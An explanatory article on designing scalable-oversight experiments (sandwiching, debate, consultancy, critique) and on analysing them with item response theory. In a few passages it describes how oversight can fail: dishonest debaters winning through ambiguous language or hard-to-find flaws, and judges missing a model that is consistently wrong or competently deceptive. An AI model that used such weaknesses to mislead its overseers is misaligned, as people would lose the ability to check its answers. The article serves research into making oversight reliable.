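# Designing oversight experiments whose results extrapolate to harder tasks and stronger models

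## What does an oversight experiment measure, and what is it meant to predict?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where they are more capable than their supervisors. Developers shape a model largely by having a person, or a model standing in for one, rate its outputs, and then training it towards outputs that rate well. When the rater cannot tell a correct output from a convincing wrong one, training rewards both. Researchers have proposed ways to help the rater, such as having two models debate the answer or having one model criticise another's work.

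An oversight experiment tests whether a particular kind of help enables a *judge*, either a person or a weaker model, to tell whether an answer from a more capable *overseen model* is right. A fixed procedure, the *oversight protocol*, determines what help the judge gets. The experimenter has the correct answers, called the *ground truth*, hides them from the judge, and counts how often the judge decides correctly.

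Researchers run oversight experiments on tasks whose answers somebody can check, and hope to learn about the tasks that matter most, where nobody has the correct answers. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep a system honest. Their example is an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, on assignments that would take a person five to fifteen days. They point out that human judgement can be compared with ground truth in mathematics, but the result may not carry over to fields where no such comparison is possible. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), it is unclear whether existing oversight proposals work at all on research tasks of this sort.

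### Sandwiching

The standard design is *sandwiching*. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues set it out in full and first tried it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group, the non-experts, understand the task and act in good faith, but without help they lack the knowledge or skill to do it reliably or to supervise a model doing it. The model has most of the necessary skill but does not reliably use it as intended. The more capable group, the experts, can tell good work from bad.

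The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting the experts or anything they have written. The experts' only role is to grade the results at the end. Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on a good deal of debunked research and amateur opinion. The experiment would test whether people with no clinical training, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature, can get the model to give only appropriate advice. Clinicians would grade the attempt afterwards.

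The full design has two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and experts then compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. The outer loop repeats this with revised oversight techniques and ends with a judgment on whether any technique of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often and how badly such techniques fail. Bowman and colleagues ultimately want a technique that gets the inner loop right on the first attempt, over many tasks and with increasingly capable models, because in real use there will be no experts to run the outer loop. An experiment can show that a technique meets this goal only if the results extrapolate to other tasks and stronger models.

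Their own experiment simplified the design by keeping the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but not retrain it, and by replacing the experts with an answer key to multiple-choice questions. People who chatted with the unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than they had done unaided, which was enough to show that such experiments are feasible. But without experts, the experiment could not measure how well the model could have done under the best available supervision.

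Many later experiments also replace the human judge with a weak model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did this on nine tasks with 128 questions each, using about five million model calls. No study with human judges could be that large. They also used different judge models to vary the capability gap between the judge and the overseen model. They list the absence of human judges as a limitation.

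Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, took the substitution further, on an open-ended task in which a strong model writes the requirements document for a website that a non-expert wants. In their main test, on 37 cases, one model played the non-expert and another graded the documents against requirements drawn from real websites. They also ran smaller checks with real users. For one of the models they tested, asking the user a structured series of easy questions raised the share of requirements met from 0.359 to 0.554. Because models filled all three roles in the main test, that figure applies to people only to the extent that the simulated user is ignorant and confused in the ways that people are.

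### The protocols, on one question

Suppose the judge has to decide whether 2,047 is prime. It is not, since 23 × 89 = 2,047. Finding those factors by hand takes much longer than checking them.

In **direct answering**, the judge decides alone, without any oversight protocol, which makes it a useful baseline. Asked whether 2,047 is prime, a judge who notices that it equals 2¹¹ − 1, and remembers that 3, 7, 31 and 127 are primes of the same form, may well wrongly say yes. *Uplift* is the judge's accuracy with a protocol minus the judge's accuracy under a stated baseline. The baseline must be stated because studies use different ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses direct answering only to gauge how hard a task is. Its closest equivalent to an unaided judge sees the question and the model's proposed answer, but no argument about that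 answer.

In **consultancy**, a single model argues for an answer the experimenter assigned, and in many versions the judge can ask it questions. If the question is whether 2047 is prime, a consultant assigned "not prime" can give the factors, 23 and 89, while one assigned "prime" might point out that 3, 7, 31 and 127 are prime and, like 2047, one less than a power of two. Kenton and colleagues ran every question both ways, so their judges faced a wrong argument exactly half the time. They meant this to imitate the worst case of training on human feedback, where the human cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

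In **open consultancy**, the model argues for the answer it chose itself. The judge sees the factors if the model found them, but hears only the case for "prime" if the pattern misled the model.

**Debate**, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, shows the judge arguments for both sides. One model argues from the pattern that 2,047 is prime, the other presents 23 × 89, and the judge can check the multiplication. In the usual version, the experimenter assigns the sides. In *open debate*, one debater chooses the answer it prefers and the other has to oppose it. In Elasky and colleagues' *proposer-critic debate*, a proposer gives its own answer and a critic may agree or disagree, so the judge gets no warning if both models believe that 2,047 is prime.

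**Critique**, the shortest version, consists of an answer, one independent assessment of it, and a verdict. Here the critic writes "23 × 89 = 2,047" and the proposer cannot reply. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals from proposer-critic debate made no measurable difference to the judge, so a single critique gave most of the benefit in fewer turns.

The example makes debate and critique look stronger than they are, because one line settles the question and the judge can check that line. With a forty-page proof, the side arguing for the wrong answer may also have a line in which the judge can find no error.

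What an accuracy of 75% means also depends on whether wrong answers are assigned to the model or chosen by it. When sides are assigned, the model may argue for a wrong answer on any question, including easy ones. In the open formats, it does so only on questions it gets wrong itself. Kenton and colleagues suspect that these questions are harder than average, and that this is why their judges did worse against consultants who had chosen a wrong answer than against consultants who had been assigned one.

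### Three extrapolations

The judge's accuracy under a given protocol is a function *A*(*d*, *m*, *j*), where *d* is the difficulty of the task, *m* the overseen model and *j* the judge. An experiment samples this function at a few models and judges, usually averages over difficulty, and reports the result. Readers want to know the accuracy at some other point, which may differ in difficulty, model or judge.

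| Extrapolation | What changes | What stays the same | The number to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| To harder tasks | difficulty | model and judge | the judge's accuracy and uplift on questions harder than any in the test |
| To stronger models | model | questions and judge | how often the judge rejects a stronger model's wrong answers and accepts its right ones |
| To different judges | judge | questions and model | the new judge's accuracy and uplift, given the same kind of help |

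Real use would combine three changes from the study: stronger models, harder tasks, and different people checking the work. A result may hold under one of these changes but not another, and a single average accuracy is not enough to predict what happens under any of them.

A protocol's average score may not predict how it performs on harder tasks, because the average depends on the mix of questions as well as on the protocol. Suppose two protocols are each tried on 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. The judge gets 95% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones right with the first protocol, and 79% of both with the second. Both protocols average 79%, but on a test of only the hard questions the first would score 55%, which is close to coin-flipping, while the second would still score 79%. Predicting performance on even harder questions requires placing each question's difficulty on a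 common scale, which item response theory (a family of statistical models from educational testing) can provide. It also requires a reason to believe that the trend continues past the hardest question tested.

For stronger models the trouble is different. In open consultancy the judge's accuracy comes to

accuracy = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *c*

where *q* is the share of questions the model answers correctly, *r* is how often the judge accepts a right answer, and *c* is how often the judge catches a wrong one. On the tasks where Kenton and colleagues gave judge and consultant the same text-only material, the consultant chose the right answer 84% of the time. A judge who accepted everything would have scored 84% there and caught nothing. Replace the consultant with a model that is right 95% of the time, and the same judge scores 95%, still without catching anything. The average has gone up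 by eleven points and the oversight is as useless as before.

Actual judges came close to this. In open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues' judges were highly accurate when the consultant had chosen correctly and did badly when it had not. In open debate, they were much better at spotting wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. A stronger model would also change *r* and *c*, because it argues better, but the direction of the change is hard to predict. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters raised judge accuracy slightly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) is the most direct attempt to measure the effect. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, it covers four games, and in all of them oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

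*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges on debates drawn from the same set of 100 pairs of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With GPT-5.2 as judge, accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though a drop of that size could be chance (*p* = 0.068). Someone who tested only Claude Sonnet 4 and extrapolated to people would have predicted a drop in accuracy instead of a rise.

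The model judges started at about 85%, while the human sample was balanced so that roughly half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. The two groups therefore differed in prior knowledge as well as in being models or humans, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

Elasky and colleagues compared proposer-critic debate with open consultancy on programming problems and logic puzzles, using five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge. They measured performance by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Debate gained 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three pairings, and 1.4 and −0.2 points in the other two. The mean gain is about 9 points, but no single pairing's gain was close to that. One of the 14-point gains also shrank to 7.3 under a simpler prompt. Because the model and judge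 both change from one pairing to the next, and sometimes the task does too, the results do not establish which change made the benefit disappear. Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge actually checks what the critic says. Extrapolating from the results requires a further assumption of this kind, but this one rests on five cases, and they call it a hypothesis.

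### An open question of design

Researchers have not settled how to run these experiments. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* argues that existing experiments, most of them on debate, do not generalise even to other protocols. In its *Cognitive Science* agenda, the UK AI Security Institute lists the design of human trials as a research problem and proposes small trials to improve later ones.

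UK AISI asks this because design has mattered before. Earlier human studies at OpenAI found that a dishonest debater could win by using ambiguous language or by making arguments whose flaws were too hard to find. The OpenAI researchers proposed cross-examination as a remedy for the ambiguity, but more recent human debate experiments have left it out. UK AISI wants someone to test whether its benefit replicates, but warns that the test will be awkward to build because cross-examination relies on snapshots of a debater's mental state. An experimenter can save these snapshots for a model but cannot fully reproduce them with a person.

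## How much of a good result comes from judges who already knew the answer?

A judge can score well in an oversight experiment without checking anything the model says, by giving the answers they already know and accepting the model's answers to the other questions. The pair then beats both the judge alone and the model alone, which counts as success in a sandwiching experiment.

Bowman and colleagues got such a result in 2022. They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. The first, MMLU, consists largely of questions from practice exams, from high school level to professional qualifications. The second, QuALITY, has questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five. Five people worked on each set. They first answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI assistant, then a different 100 alone.

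| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

For the best-prompting scores, the assistant wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version a preference model rated highest. The assistant is weak by current standards, but people working with it beat its best score by about ten points on both sets.

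These figures leave out two people. On each set, one of the five did far better unaided than the other four, scoring 84% against their average of 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. Both also beat the model's best score. Bowman and colleagues dropped them because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can supply. They could not fully rule out cheating, but thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They also acknowledged that dropping such people makes it harder to notice when assistance fails to help.

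### What a judge could score by answering or deferring

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Confirmation bias* that some of the MMLU gain came from an *answer-or-defer strategy*, in which judges answer from their own knowledge when they have it and otherwise accept the model's answer. A short calculation, not from either paper, gives the score this strategy alone would produce.

Let *k* be the share of questions the judge knows and *m* the share the model gets right. Suppose that the model is equally accurate on the questions the judge knows and on the others. The judge gets all the known questions right and a fraction *m* of the rest:

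accuracy of the pair = *k* + (1 − *k*)*m* = *m* + *k*(1 − *m*)

The pair therefore beats the model by *k*(1 − *m*), the share of questions that the judge knows and the model gets wrong.

The unaided score overstates *k* because people who guess among four options are right a quarter of the time. If participants guessed blindly whenever they did not know the answer, then 0.572 = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on MMLU, which gives *k* = 0.43. The strategy would then score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that participants scored. On QuALITY, *k* is 0.31 and the predicted score is 72.0%, but participants scored 76.8%.

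The close match on MMLU is partly luck. Each condition had only 100 questions, and the two conditions used different questions, so either human score could easily be off by several points. The prediction also depends on its assumptions. The strategy improves on the model's score only when the model gets a question wrong and the judge knows the answer, and models tend to do better on questions that are easy for people. If the model got 75% of the questions the judge knows right, instead of 57.2%, the strategy would score 68%, and something else would have to explain the other seven points. On the other hand, participants may have got better answers from the model than direct questioning did. With the best-prompting scores for *m*, the strategy would reach 80.4% on MMLU and 77.3% on QuALITY, slightly more than participants achieved on either.

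The calculation also assumes that judges always know whether they know the answer, and that they never narrow four options down to two before guessing. It therefore shows that participants could have reached their scores without telling good arguments from bad ones, but not how they actually reached them.

A gain that comes from judges already knowing the answer disappears on the harder tasks and with the stronger models for which an oversight experiment is supposed to predict results. The table shows by how many percentage points answering or deferring beats the model.

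| Share of questions the judge knows | Model 57.2% accurate | Model 80% accurate | Model 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 18.4 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 8.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Better models move the result to the right and harder questions move it down. The model also usually makes more errors on harder questions, which leaves more to correct, but the gain can never exceed *k*. A judge using this strategy accepts every right answer from the model and catches a wrong one only if the judge already knew the right answer, so the judge catches no errors on the questions for which people need oversight.

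The same arithmetic shows how Bowman and colleagues changed their results by dropping their strongest participants. Someone who scores 84% unaided on MMLU knows about 79% of the answers, and would reach 91% by giving those answers and deferring to the model on the rest. That is 34 points better than the model alone but only 7 points better than the person alone. For the other four participants, both differences are about 18 points. Dropping the strong participant therefore makes the model's help look larger and the person's contribution look smaller.

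### What the transcripts show

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts of these conversations and counted the messages participants sent for each question. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong (*p* = 0.013), and they did best on the questions where they sent none. Each additional message was associated with a 7% drop in the odds of a correct answer. The difference was larger in a replication Bowman and colleagues had run with a stronger model, where participants averaged 3.61 messages when right and 5.80 when wrong, and each additional message was associated with a 15% drop in the odds. On QuALITY the averages were almost identical, at 4.53 and 4.54.

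People who answer at once when they know, and consult the model when they don't, would produce the MMLU pattern. Almost anyone else would too, because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. Even a participant who questioned the model skilfully and gained from every extra message would have the longest conversations on the questions they were most likely to get wrong. Comparing participants who answered the same question would remove some of this problem, though those who talked longest might still be those who knew least. Settling the matter would require knowing how each participant would have answered without help, which Bowman and colleagues tested on a different set of questions.

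The message counts also suggest that participants generally did more than defer to the model. Simply deferring would take one message, but participants sent more than four on average even when they were right. Many described trying to test the model, such as by resetting the conversation and asking separately whether each option was true or false. Recchia and colleagues therefore say only that answering or deferring may explain some of the gains.

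Participants often failed to uncover the model's errors in these conversations. Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers in a confidence-weighted vote. The combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong.

Voting also raised the score of people working with the model more on QuALITY (from 76.8% to 86.0%) than on MMLU (from 75.4% to 78.0%). A vote corrects mistakes that people make separately but not mistakes that they share, and people who defer to the same model will share many. The larger improvement on QuALITY therefore suggests that participants did more independent checking there. They could ask the model for a quotation and then search for it in the story, whereas other experiments hide the text from the judge. The conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues,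 2026) argues that answering alone or deferring to the model would have been useless on QuALITY because nobody had time to read the story. That goes slightly too far, since unaided participants scored 48.6% where guessing gives 25%. Still, QuALITY is the better evidence of the two that people were overseeing the model.

### Two experiments on unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, on subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, an artificial language. Every question had two options, and the model's own answers were right 75% of the time.

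In the first, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, one per subject, first alone and then after talking to a GPT-3.5 model. Recchia and colleagues gave them the interrogation techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, a success relative to unaided judges, but participants would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's answers (*p* = 0.007 for the difference).

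Participants even fell short of the answer-or-defer benchmark. Their unaided accuracy of 55% on two-option questions means they knew about 10% of the answers, so answering those questions themselves and deferring to the model on the rest would have given them 77.5%. But to do that, they would have had to recognise which answers they knew. When they initially reported being more than "just guessing", they were right only 60% of the time, so trusting those answers over the model's would have lowered their accuracy.

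Each participant had exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly when asked directly. Participants caught 72 of these 192 errors, or 37.5%, fewer than they would have caught by tossing a coin. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20, the model had simply switched to the right answer. In 40, the participant had drawn contradictory statements from the model, pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways, or both. Only one participant reported knowing the answer beforehand. The choice of subjects had therefore removed most of the prior knowledge, leaving participants with a modest ability to catch a model contradicting itself. Recchia and colleagues expect this to fail against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

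Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation began. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy (73% versus 69%). In an exploratory analysis, however, participants who had read the arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

The second experiment gave people far more opportunity to check the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it on the web without AI tools. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%, so neither scored higher than GPT-4's own 75%. Experts reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got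 wrong and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. They would average that if, on each question, 46% of them found the answer through research and the rest guessed. People who relied on their research when it settled the question and on the model otherwise would then have scored about 86%. The actual participants gained nothing from having both sources. The 86% estimate is rough because Recchia and colleagues did not randomly assign the ten people, whose scores ranged from 50% to 90%.

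Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants were more confident in the model's answer after researching the question than before, even when the answer was wrong. One participant who found nothing to contradict a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but a layperson searching the web on a difficult point of law might find support for the wrong answer even without having seen the model's view. To distinguish between these explanations, a study would need to randomly assign a large group to research the same questions with the model's answer hidden.

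Both results fit a pattern found in a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues cite. Teams of people and AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend open consultancy as a baseline for oversight experiments. They know of no published test in which human judges overseeing a frontier model did better under another protocol. If a protocol beats unaided judges but not open consultancy, it may add nothing beyond what the judges would gain by listening to the model.

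### When the judge is a model

AI judges depend on their own knowledge in a similar way. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Human analysts marked each answer right or wrong, and five of the models then graded the answers. The paper measured agreement between the models and the analysts separately for questions that the grading model could and could not answer itself. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two graders always agree.

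When the models graded one answer at a time, Llama 3.3 70B's agreement with the humans reached a kappa of 0.62 on questions it could answer and 0.21 on those it could not. GPT-4o scored 0.46 and 0.21, and Phi 4, a smaller model, scored 0.48 and 0.07. One weak judge, Yi 1.5 34B, had low agreement on both kinds of question. In a later revision of the paper, all five judges agreed less with the humans on the questions they had got wrong.

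Here too, difficulty could be the cause, since questions that defeat a model may be hard to grade for other reasons. Kappa also tends to be lower when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, as can happen on very easy or very hard questions. But Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judge the answer, which the transcripts of Bowman's conversations did not allow. With a correct solution written by a person, Llama's kappa on the questions it had failed rose from 0.21 to 0.72, almost the same as on the questions it could answer (0.74). With its own solution as the reference, it rose only to 0.34. So the judges had trouble grading these questions mostly because they lacked the answer. They seem to grade largely by solving the problem and comparing results, which works only as far as they can solve it.

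*Do Before You Judge* (2025) proposes measuring the same link question by question. It records whether the judge can answer the question and whether it grades another model's answer correctly, then calculates the correlation between the two, controlling for whether the graded answer was right. Without that control, a judge that approves nearly everything would seem to grade better on easy questions because more of the answers to them are right.

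Knowing the answer does not guarantee good judgement. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong programs for problems they could solve from scratch. Recchia and colleagues also raise a doubt about *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, in which stronger judges did better at judging debates while question difficulty stayed fixed. The stronger judges may have followed the arguments better, or they may just have known more of the answers.

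### The trouble with dropping the questions a judge got right

If experimenters try to control for prior knowledge by first asking each judge all the questions and then testing the protocol only on the ones that judge got wrong, they will measure an uplift even if the protocol has no effect.

Discarding the questions a judge answers correctly without help can make a useless protocol look effective. If a judge who knows none of the answers guesses on 100 two-option questions, about 50 guesses will be right. Discarding those questions leaves about 50 on which the judge's unaided accuracy is 0%. If the judge then guesses again with the help of a useless protocol, about 25 of the 50 guesses will be right, so accuracy appears to rise from 0% to 50%. With four options, the false gain would be 25 percentage points.

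The experimenter also can't just subtract 50 points. A judge who gave a wrong answer because of a firm misconception will probably give it again, so the unaided retest score could be anywhere between 0% and 50%. And if judges realize that the retest only includes questions they got wrong, they can switch their answer each time and score 100%.

The experimenter can fix the comparison by adding a control group of judges who go through the same selection and then answer the remaining questions again without help. The experimenter then compares their second scores with the scores of the judges who used the protocol. Alternatively, one group of people can supply the answers used to pick the hard questions, while another group takes the test. Five people may still have failed a question through bad luck, but that luck does not carry over to new judges, because the experimenter measures their unaided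 scores afresh.

Bowman and colleagues removed people instead of questions, which carries a similar risk when a cut-off falls in the middle of a cluster of scores. But their gap was 27 points on MMLU and 40 on QuALITY, far too wide to be explained by luck on 100 questions. Recchia and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing subjects that most people know nothing about, without selecting on anyone's answers, so their results apply to judges with almost no relevant knowledge. An expert reviewing work slightly beyond their own competence might have more knowledge to check it with.

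### Asking what judges believe first

Carro and colleagues recorded what each judge believed before the protocol began, and they kept all their questions, including those that judges did well on the first time. The 507 judges were divided among five variants of the experiment, and each saw a single debate or consultancy. They first chose between two statements on a subject such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the protocol, they chose and rated again. Because each judge answered twice and no questions were discarded, the difference between the two scores does not contain the false uplift just described.

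Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant increase (*p* = 0.028). In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not.

However, the debate group started about ten points below the consultancy group. Debate gained 16.3 points and consultancy lost 2.5, but more than half of that 18.8-point difference comes from the different starting points. After the protocol, the debate group was only 8.9 points ahead. The reported percentages fit 53 correct answers from 92 judges after debate and 39 from 80 after consultancy. With groups of that size, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four.

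The debate group's low starting accuracy also made improvement easier. On a question with two options, 41.3% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. If some of the group had guessed badly the first time, their second answers would tend towards 50% whatever they read in between. If they instead held real misconceptions, debate had more to correct than consultancy did.

Participants in two other groups in the same study also read a debate and answered individually, before discussing the question with other people or with AI models. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, weighted by the numbers of judges that the percentages imply, accuracy rose from about 48.5% to 58.6%. Ten points is probably a better estimate of how much debate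 helped these judges than sixteen. Prior knowledge still cannot easily explain the gain, since on average the judges began at the level of guessing.

Unequal starting points matter even more in the comparison with AI judges, because the larger models started far above the people. A judge who starts at 93% can gain at most seven points, so comparing raw gains favours the people. GPT-5.2 improved by 5.6 points, which removed 37% of its initial errors, while the human debate group's 16.3-point improvement removed 28%. Several other AI judges showed no significant benefit from debate. Gemini 3 Flash went from 92.9% to 96.0% and GPT-4o from 86.4% to 84.8%, neither a significant change, and Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

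Recording judges' beliefs also reveals changes that average accuracy hides. In some runs, Carro and colleagues instructed the AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, average accuracy changed little, from 52.3% to 50.8% with debate and from 51.5% to 48% with consultancy. But debate slightly strengthened judges' initial beliefs. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with a false one. Consultancy moved both groups towards the middle, from 92% to 75% and from 11% to 21%. A model told to believe something may be role-playing, so people with genuine misconceptions might react differently.

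A correct first answer still does not show that the judge knew the answer. On a two-option question, about half of the judges who know nothing will choose correctly, and judges' stated confidence is only a rough guide to who was guessing. Separating knowledge from luck requires many answers from each judge and many judges on each question.

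## How does item response theory put tasks and test-takers on one scale?

An average score depends on both who took the test and which questions were in it. Suppose judge A gets 80% of the questions right on one test and judge B gets 60% right on another. B may know less than A or may have had harder questions, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone. Likewise, if 40% of people answer a question correctly, the question may be hard or the people may be badly prepared. Bowman and colleagues' participants answered different questions with and without the assistant, so if either set was harder, that difference affected the measured gain.

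Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that give each test-taker, human or machine, an *ability* and each question, or *item*, a separate *difficulty*. Both are positions on one scale, and a computer program estimates them together from the record of who answered which items correctly. Psychologists and statisticians developed the models for educational tests, mostly in the 1950s and 1960s.

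### The Rasch model

The simplest version takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. Write θ for the test-taker's ability and *b* for the item's difficulty. The probability of a right answer is

P = σ(θ − *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters.

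| Ability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The unit of the scale is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A test-taker one logit above an item has odds of 2.7 to 1 of answering it correctly, and each further logit multiplies the odds by 2.7.

Suppose the questions cannot be guessed, and that judge A's questions all have a difficulty of −1 and judge B's all have a difficulty of 1. A's score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or 1.39 logits, so A's ability is −1 + 1.39 = 0.39. B's score of 60% is 0.41 logits, so B's ability is 1 + 0.41 = 1.41. B is the better judge by about one logit, and should score 92% on A's test, while A should score 35% on B's.

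Truong and Koyejo (2025), in the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science*, explain that followers of Rasch regard this model as special because, if it fits, a comparison of two test-takers doesn't depend on which items the experimenter uses. When B's odds on an item are divided by A's odds on the same item, the difficulty cancels, leaving e^(θ_B − θ_A). Elo ratings, which rank chess players and chatbots, use the same formula with an opponent in place of the item. In an oversight experiment, the model can also include a term for the help a judge receives.

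### Discrimination and guessing

The Rasch model assumes that success rises equally steeply with ability on every item. Real items differ. A badly worded question may trip up strong and weak test-takers almost equally, while another question may turn on a single idea that people either have or lack. The two-parameter model gives each item a *discrimination*, *a*, which sets the steepness:

P = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

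| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| *a* = 1 (as in the Rasch table) | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| *a* = 2 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

On a two-choice item, these figures can only be the chance that the test-taker *knows* the answer, since somebody who knows nothing will still be right half the time. The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor, *c*:

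P = *c* + (1 − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

This is the arithmetic that separated knowledge from lucky guesses in Bowman and colleagues' unaided scores, except that the chance of knowing now varies with the judge and the question. With two options and *c* = 0.5, the chances of a right answer become:

| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.5 | 63% | 69% | 75% | 81% | 87% |
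| *a* = 1 | 56% | 63% | 75% | 87% | 94% |
| *a* = 2 | 51% | 56% | 75% | 94% | 99% |

When ability equals difficulty, a test-taker now scores 75% instead of 50%. The general value is (1 + *c*)/2 (Harris, 1989, *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models*). Harris follows an older convention that puts an extra factor of 1.7 in front of *a*, so a discrimination of 1 in that notation is 1.7 in the notation used here. Anyone borrowing published item values has to check which notation applies.

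The floor is hard to estimate because it shows only in the answers of test-takers whose ability is far below an item's difficulty, and a test may have few of them. For two-choice questions, an experimenter can fix the floor at 0.5, but then the formula can't predict accuracy below 50% at any ability level, and misconceptions can push accuracy lower than that. When Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about a topic, it got 13% of two-choice questions right before hearing a debate.

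### Fitting the scale

The raw material is a *response matrix*, a table with a row for each test-taker, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for right or wrong. Take 20 judges who each answer the same 10 open-ended items. A program fitting the Rasch model might proceed like this:

1. It sets every ability and difficulty to 0, which predicts a 50% chance in every cell and so 5 right answers per judge.
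2. It compares the predictions with the data. A judge with 7 right answers has 2 more than predicted, so the program raises that judge's ability. An item that only 6 of the 20 judges got right has 4 fewer right answers than predicted, so the program raises its difficulty.
3. It recalculates every prediction from the new values and adjusts again, until each judge's and each item's predicted total matches the actual one.

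The result is the set of values under which the observed table is most probable. In symbols, the program maximises

ℓ = Σ [*Y*(θ − *b*) − ln(1 + e^(θ − *b*))]

summed over all the cells, where *Y* is the 1 or 0 in the cell. The slope of ℓ with respect to one judge's ability is the sum of *Y* − P over that judge's answers, which is exactly the surplus in step 2.

This procedure gives no finite ability estimate for a judge who gets everything right, because a higher ability always fits a perfect score better. The same problem arises for a judge who gets everything wrong, and for an item that everybody or nobody answers correctly. Analysts usually handle perfect and zero scores by adding a prior, an assumption that most abilities lie within a few logits of the average, which pulls extreme estimates toward that average.

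Short tests also bias the difficulty estimates, because each ability is estimated from only a few answers and its error carries over into the difficulties. Recruiting more judges does not remove this bias. Truong and Koyejo consider it small with more than 100 items. For shorter tests, an analyst can assume that abilities follow a bell curve and average over it, estimating only the difficulties at first. Even then, individual abilities can't be estimated reliably in a study like Carro and colleagues', where each person judged a single question.

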